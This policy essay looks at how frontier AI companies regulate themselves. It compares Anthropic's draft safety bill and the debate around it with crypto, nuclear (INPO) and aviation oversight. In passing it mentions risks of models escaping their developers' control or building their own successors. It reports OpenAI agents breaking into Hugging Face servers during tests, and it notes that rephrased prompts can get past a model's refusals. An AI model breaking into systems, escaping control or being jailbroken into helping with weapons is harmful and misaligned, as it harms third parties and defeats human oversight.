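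Anthropic has faced accusations from opposing sides over a draft AI safety bill that it gave to congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

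In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim called the draft much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Sacks complained that the draft, which covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, was too broad. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

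A rough calculation supports Sacks on this point. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. California's threshold is ten times higher.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft from Anthropic becomes the starting point for negotiation, so its omissions matter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise the bill.

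On November 30 Amodei published a stricter outline. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and government power over the pace of development. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture". According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks had suggested in September that the labs slow down on their own and that product liability (lawsuits over harm) should discipline them. Liability would not let large companies write the entry rules, but a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Sacks also has an interest here, as an investor in a business that depends on startups.

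Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei argues big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has begun to follow the outline voluntarily. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a company that already meets a rule pays little extra when the rule becomes law, while its competitors have to catch up.

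### Weak rules or burdensome ones

Critics of AI lobbying often conflate the worry that companies want weak rules for everyone with the opposite worry that leading companies want strict rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. A law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.07% of revenue from a company with $30 billion in annual revenue and 20% from one with $100 million. The larger company might support the law even if it did nothing for safety.

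The table lists evidence that could help to tell the two apart.

| Evidence | If a company wants weak rules | If a company wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | It argues for covering as few models as possible | It argues for including smaller developers |
| Help for small firms, such as free testing | It doesn't much care | It opposes the help |
| Duties it asks for | Vague ones | Strict ones that it already meets |
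| Penalties | It asks for low ones | It accepts high ones, since it expects to comply |
| After the law takes effect | Hardly anyone changes what they do | Rivals delay products or leave, while the company carries on as before |

A company that sincerely wants safer AI should accept new burdens, including rules that could block its next model. It should also accept exemptions for developers whose models pose little danger.

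Anthropic's leaked draft has features from both columns. The conditions for blocking a model were hard to meet, which suits a company that wants freedom to release its models, and the low computing threshold would have burdened smaller developers. Careless drafting could also explain the threshold, and if so, Anthropic should be willing to raise it in the revised bill.

The November outline better supports Anthropic's claim of sincerity, because it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The effect of the wait depends on which models the new one is compared with. If it must be stronger than any model already in use, the wait mostly slows the leader and lets others catch up. If it only has to be stronger than the same company's earlier models, a rival six months behind must also wait, at a level the leader has already passed, and the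 rule protects the leader's position. The bill's wording would settle which comparison applies, and successive drafts would show who asked for a change. The public can compare versions of the June order only because somebody leaked the first one.

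## Where AI differs from crypto

Courts, journalists and bankruptcy examiners studied FTX because it collapsed. An exchange that signed a code and followed it would have left little public record. The best-documented crypto cases are therefore a poor guide to how industry codes usually turn out.

Suppose 100 exchanges sign a code and 100 similar exchanges don't. Over ten years, 10 of the signatories fail and 20 of the others do, so signing seems to have halved the risk. But a researcher who examines only the 30 collapses will find 10 signatories that failed anyway, and may well conclude that codes are useless. Nobody has the real figures for crypto. None of the six companies behind the 2014 statement on Mt. Gox later collapsed with its customers' money. That could mean that the statement helped, or only that careful firms wrote it.

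A single case can still show how a safeguard fails. Tether received $382 million hours before an accountant counted its cash, which shows a weakness in announced checks even if every other issuer was honest. The crypto record supports narrow claims like this much better than it supports the claim that self-regulation usually fails. The studies of Responsible Care and Gujarat's pollution auditors are stronger evidence because both had comparison groups.

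Many crypto codes were also too weak to test self-regulation. ADAM had no inspectors, so its failure to stop FTX is weak evidence of what a body with inspectors would have achieved. This is a good defense of self-regulation in general, but a poorer defense of the White House Accord, which has no penalties and no common body to inspect the signatories.

### Honest companies under pressure

FTX was a fraud, but most broken AI promises don't look like fraud. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford acknowledges in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the change may have been justified, but points out that companies can withdraw such promises whenever they like, with few immediate consequences.

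Wildeford describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year if both finish their safety tests before every release. If only one skips the tests, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both skip them, each earns $7 billion, because accidents scare customers away. Each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn less than if both had tested.

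A reliable penalty of a little over $4 billion would make testing the better choice for both companies. An honest company might welcome the penalty if it also applied to its competitor, but a fraudster has no reason to want enforcement. An honest company is also more likely to show an auditor its real documents. The absence of fraud therefore makes audits and industry bodies more promising for AI than they were for FTX, but it doesn't make companies any more likely to keep an unenforced promise under competitive pressure.

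Large investment banks before the 2008 crisis are a closer parallel to AI labs than FTX is, because they could misjudge their risks without lying to anyone. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary program that left these banks to assess much of their own risk, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined self-regulation in several industries. Firms such as Bear Stearns then underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

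### What makes AI harder to police

Accountants can count a crypto exchange's reserves, but there is no agreed unit for measuring AI safety. When Mazars reported that Binance held 97% of the bitcoin it owed, readers could work out how many coins were missing. It is harder to judge how safe a model is if it refuses 97% of requests for help with a weapon. Someone who tries 100 different wordings would still get at least one answer about 95% of the time, if each attempt is independent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about when an aircraft is fit to fly. That disagreement gives a company more room to choose a flattering test.

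FTX's customers could ask for their money back, and their withdrawals exposed the fraud. But people who never use a chatbot can't avoid the risk that someone else will use one to attack their hospital's computers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains why this difference matters for private checks. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, an apparent conflict of interest, but buyers want honest tests because a faulty toaster usually burns the person who bought it. Much of the risk from AI falls on third parties, who have no purchase to cancel. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during tests in which Hugging Face was not the customer.

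Customers care about some kinds of safety. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data, and the security work that prevents leaks may also make the model harder to steal. But a bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Governments want AI for economic growth and military strength, so they may hesitate to punish the companies that supply it. President Trump put off signing his order on model reviews in May 2026 because he thought it could weaken America's lead over China. A government that buys a lot of AI can also demand better safeguards as a condition of sale, but so far interest in the technology seems to have made American officials more reluctant to impose binding rules.

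The most serious difference is that some AI accidents might allow no second attempt, because nobody could write better rules after an accident that killed everyone. Customers of a crypto exchange can recover from a theft if somebody replaces the coins. Industries usually improve their rules after something goes wrong. Wildeford's example is a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law.

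Even a small annual risk of an irreversible accident adds up across companies and years. Suppose twelve companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing one. The chance of at least one accident within ten years is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. Halving each company's risk would still leave about 45%. These numbers are invented, and experts disagree widely about the real ones, but the example shows why a safeguard that usually works may be good enough for a crypto exchange but not for an AI lab.

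Smaller accidents may provide warnings, however. Weil argues that precautions against them, such as stronger containment during testing, also reduce the risk of the worst accidents. The Hugging Face break-in was a chance to learn from a repairable failure.

### What makes it easier

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), training runs will cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions if current trends continue. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed only twelve companies with published safety policies. These companies know one another's work well, and researchers at rival companies were among those who noticed that Grok 4 had no safety report.

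A small group of AI labs can monitor one another more easily than hundreds of crypto exchanges could. But South Korea's alliance had only five exchanges, and its joint decision to delist the WEMIX token lasted just ten weeks. A small membership helps companies notice a breach more than it helps them punish one. The advantage will also shrink if cheaper models catch up with the leading ones.

Many people who work on AI care about its dangers and say so publicly. Google's 2018 pledge came from pressure by its own employees, who are expensive to replace. FTX had internal critics too, but it paid several of them to leave quietly. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a broken AI promise. But employees may still lose, as when Google later fired people who protested against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

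### How nuclear plants inspect one another

Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample to crypto's record of failed self-regulation. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a license to operate a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since. INPO combines peer inspection with pressure from chief executives, insurance and a public regulator.

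In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon commission described how these inspections worked. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each plant every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for up to two years. The rest joined for that one inspection and could not work for the utility that owned the plant. The team examined maintenance, training and management, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

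INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and showed them everybody's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one of the executives calling this "management by embarrassment".

Poor grades also raise a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would probably face a quick discussion about losing its coverage.

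INPO can suspend a member but can't close its plant, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, says that if a utility breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO now has 22 members, a budget of around $110 million and about 375 staff, compared with the six people METR has inside Anthropic.

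The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the parts worked together. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. The owner responded poorly, so INPO sent more inspectors and wrote to the company's chief executive. The NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to reopen, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had not fixed the plant in the roughly two years before the shutdown.

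INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which seems to contradict the case for publishing AI audits. It originally sent them to the whole industry, but Taylor and Wolak explain that inspectors softened their language because the utilities feared the consequences. INPO then stopped sending each report to other utilities, and a former chief executive said this made discussions more candid. An AI company could make the same argument for sending its auditor's report only to its board. But in the nuclear industry, the other utilities' chief executives see the grades, the industry's insurer can get copies of the reports, and the NRC inspects the plants itself.

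### How much INPO achieved

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer, and the decline sped up after Three Mile Island. INPO probably contributed, but Taylor and Wolak list other causes, including mergers, changes at the NRC and electricity prices that rewarded reliable plants. INPO is also a selected case, since people study it because the industry's record improved, just as they study FTX because it collapsed.

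The system also had a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn enough from earlier experience.

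### Could AI companies copy it?

*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists reasons other industries have struggled to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Ellis once led. The utilities had all lived through Three Mile Island, an accident that transformed their industry. They served different regions, so they competed less, and they used nearly identical technology with few secrets to protect. AI companies have had no accident on that scale, compete for the same customers, and guard their methods closely.

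An emergency shutdown can cost a nuclear plant about $10 million, so many of INPO's safety improvements pay for themselves. Taylor and Wolak, comparing nuclear power with banking, also pointed out that price regulation limited what a plant could gain by taking risks. An AI company can gain a great deal by releasing its model first and may earn nothing from a safety test.

Nuclear utilities worry so much about one another because electricity has other sources, so one accident could lead a country to close all its nuclear plants, as the German government decided to do after Fukushima. Banks have less to fear because governments consider banking essential. AI may be closer to banking. If companies expect governments to keep AI running whatever happens, an accident at a rival threatens them less, and they have less reason to pay for inspections.

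New nuclear companies are now testing how well INPO copes with conditions more like those in AI, since many of them are startups with competing designs. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. In Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some developers so that the two sides can talk at all.

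It is too early to call this a failure. INPO had signed such agreements with seven other companies, and most of the startups have no working reactor to inspect. Utilities also resisted at first. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research center, some challenged INPO in its first five years, after which the industry gave it more authority.

The government's response is more worrying. The White House wants to quadruple nuclear power by 2050, and the NRC plans fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture, but that culture developed among companies that belong to INPO. The Deepwater Horizon commission described an earlier case in which a voluntary scheme replaced regulation. Electric utilities adopted their own plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008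 a Tennessee dam gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

### Aviation's reporting system

Airlines began with voluntary safety standards, many of which later became law, and had a lot of experience to learn from. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes the safety of flying to shared data, cooperation with workers and government, and an understanding that companies should not compete on safety.

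Sharing safety information in aviation is only partly voluntary. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a European law that requires the industry to report safety incidents and authorities to exchange the information. In the United States, pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This encourages pilots to reveal near misses that nobody else would have noticed. A similar system for AI could help companies learn from models that misbehave during testing, before anyone outside is hurt.

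Aviation also shows the danger of relying too heavily on a company's own experts. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress was still examining this kind of delegation years later (Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025). But regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, whereas most governments have no comparable power over an AI model.

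### The supports AI lacks

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can serve an important function for AI, because they use the companies' own expertise and resources. Two of its seven recommendations are for national regulators, so it doesn't leave the job to companies alone. The conclusion is reasonable, but AI still lacks most of what made voluntary oversight effective in nuclear power.

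| Support | Nuclear power in the US | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Staff from other utilities help inspect every plant | None; two companies have named outside evaluators |
| Pressure from other chief executives | They see one another's grades every year | Public criticism, but no common grades |
| Insurance tied to inspections | Better grades bring lower premiums | Only proposals |
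| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC can close a plant | No US agency with a clear general power to block a model; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw one |
| Compulsory incident reports | To the NRC | In California and the EU, for some serious incidents |

The companies could provide the first two themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists best practices, research and information sharing among its aims, but not inspecting or grading members. Peer inspectors would see trade secrets, so the companies would probably have to start with subjects such as protecting model weights. They share an interest in that and can exchange methods without revealing how they train their models.

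Governments would have to supply most of the rest, perhaps including a reason for AI companies to care about their rivals' mistakes. Under US nuclear law, an accident at one reactor can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay for the harm. Weil suggests a similar rule for AI, which would bind every leading developer, unlike a mutual insurer that companies could decline to join. Each company would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected, even if governments treat AI as too important to shut down. But even together, the companies could not pay for the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI disaster of that size would be beyond their means.
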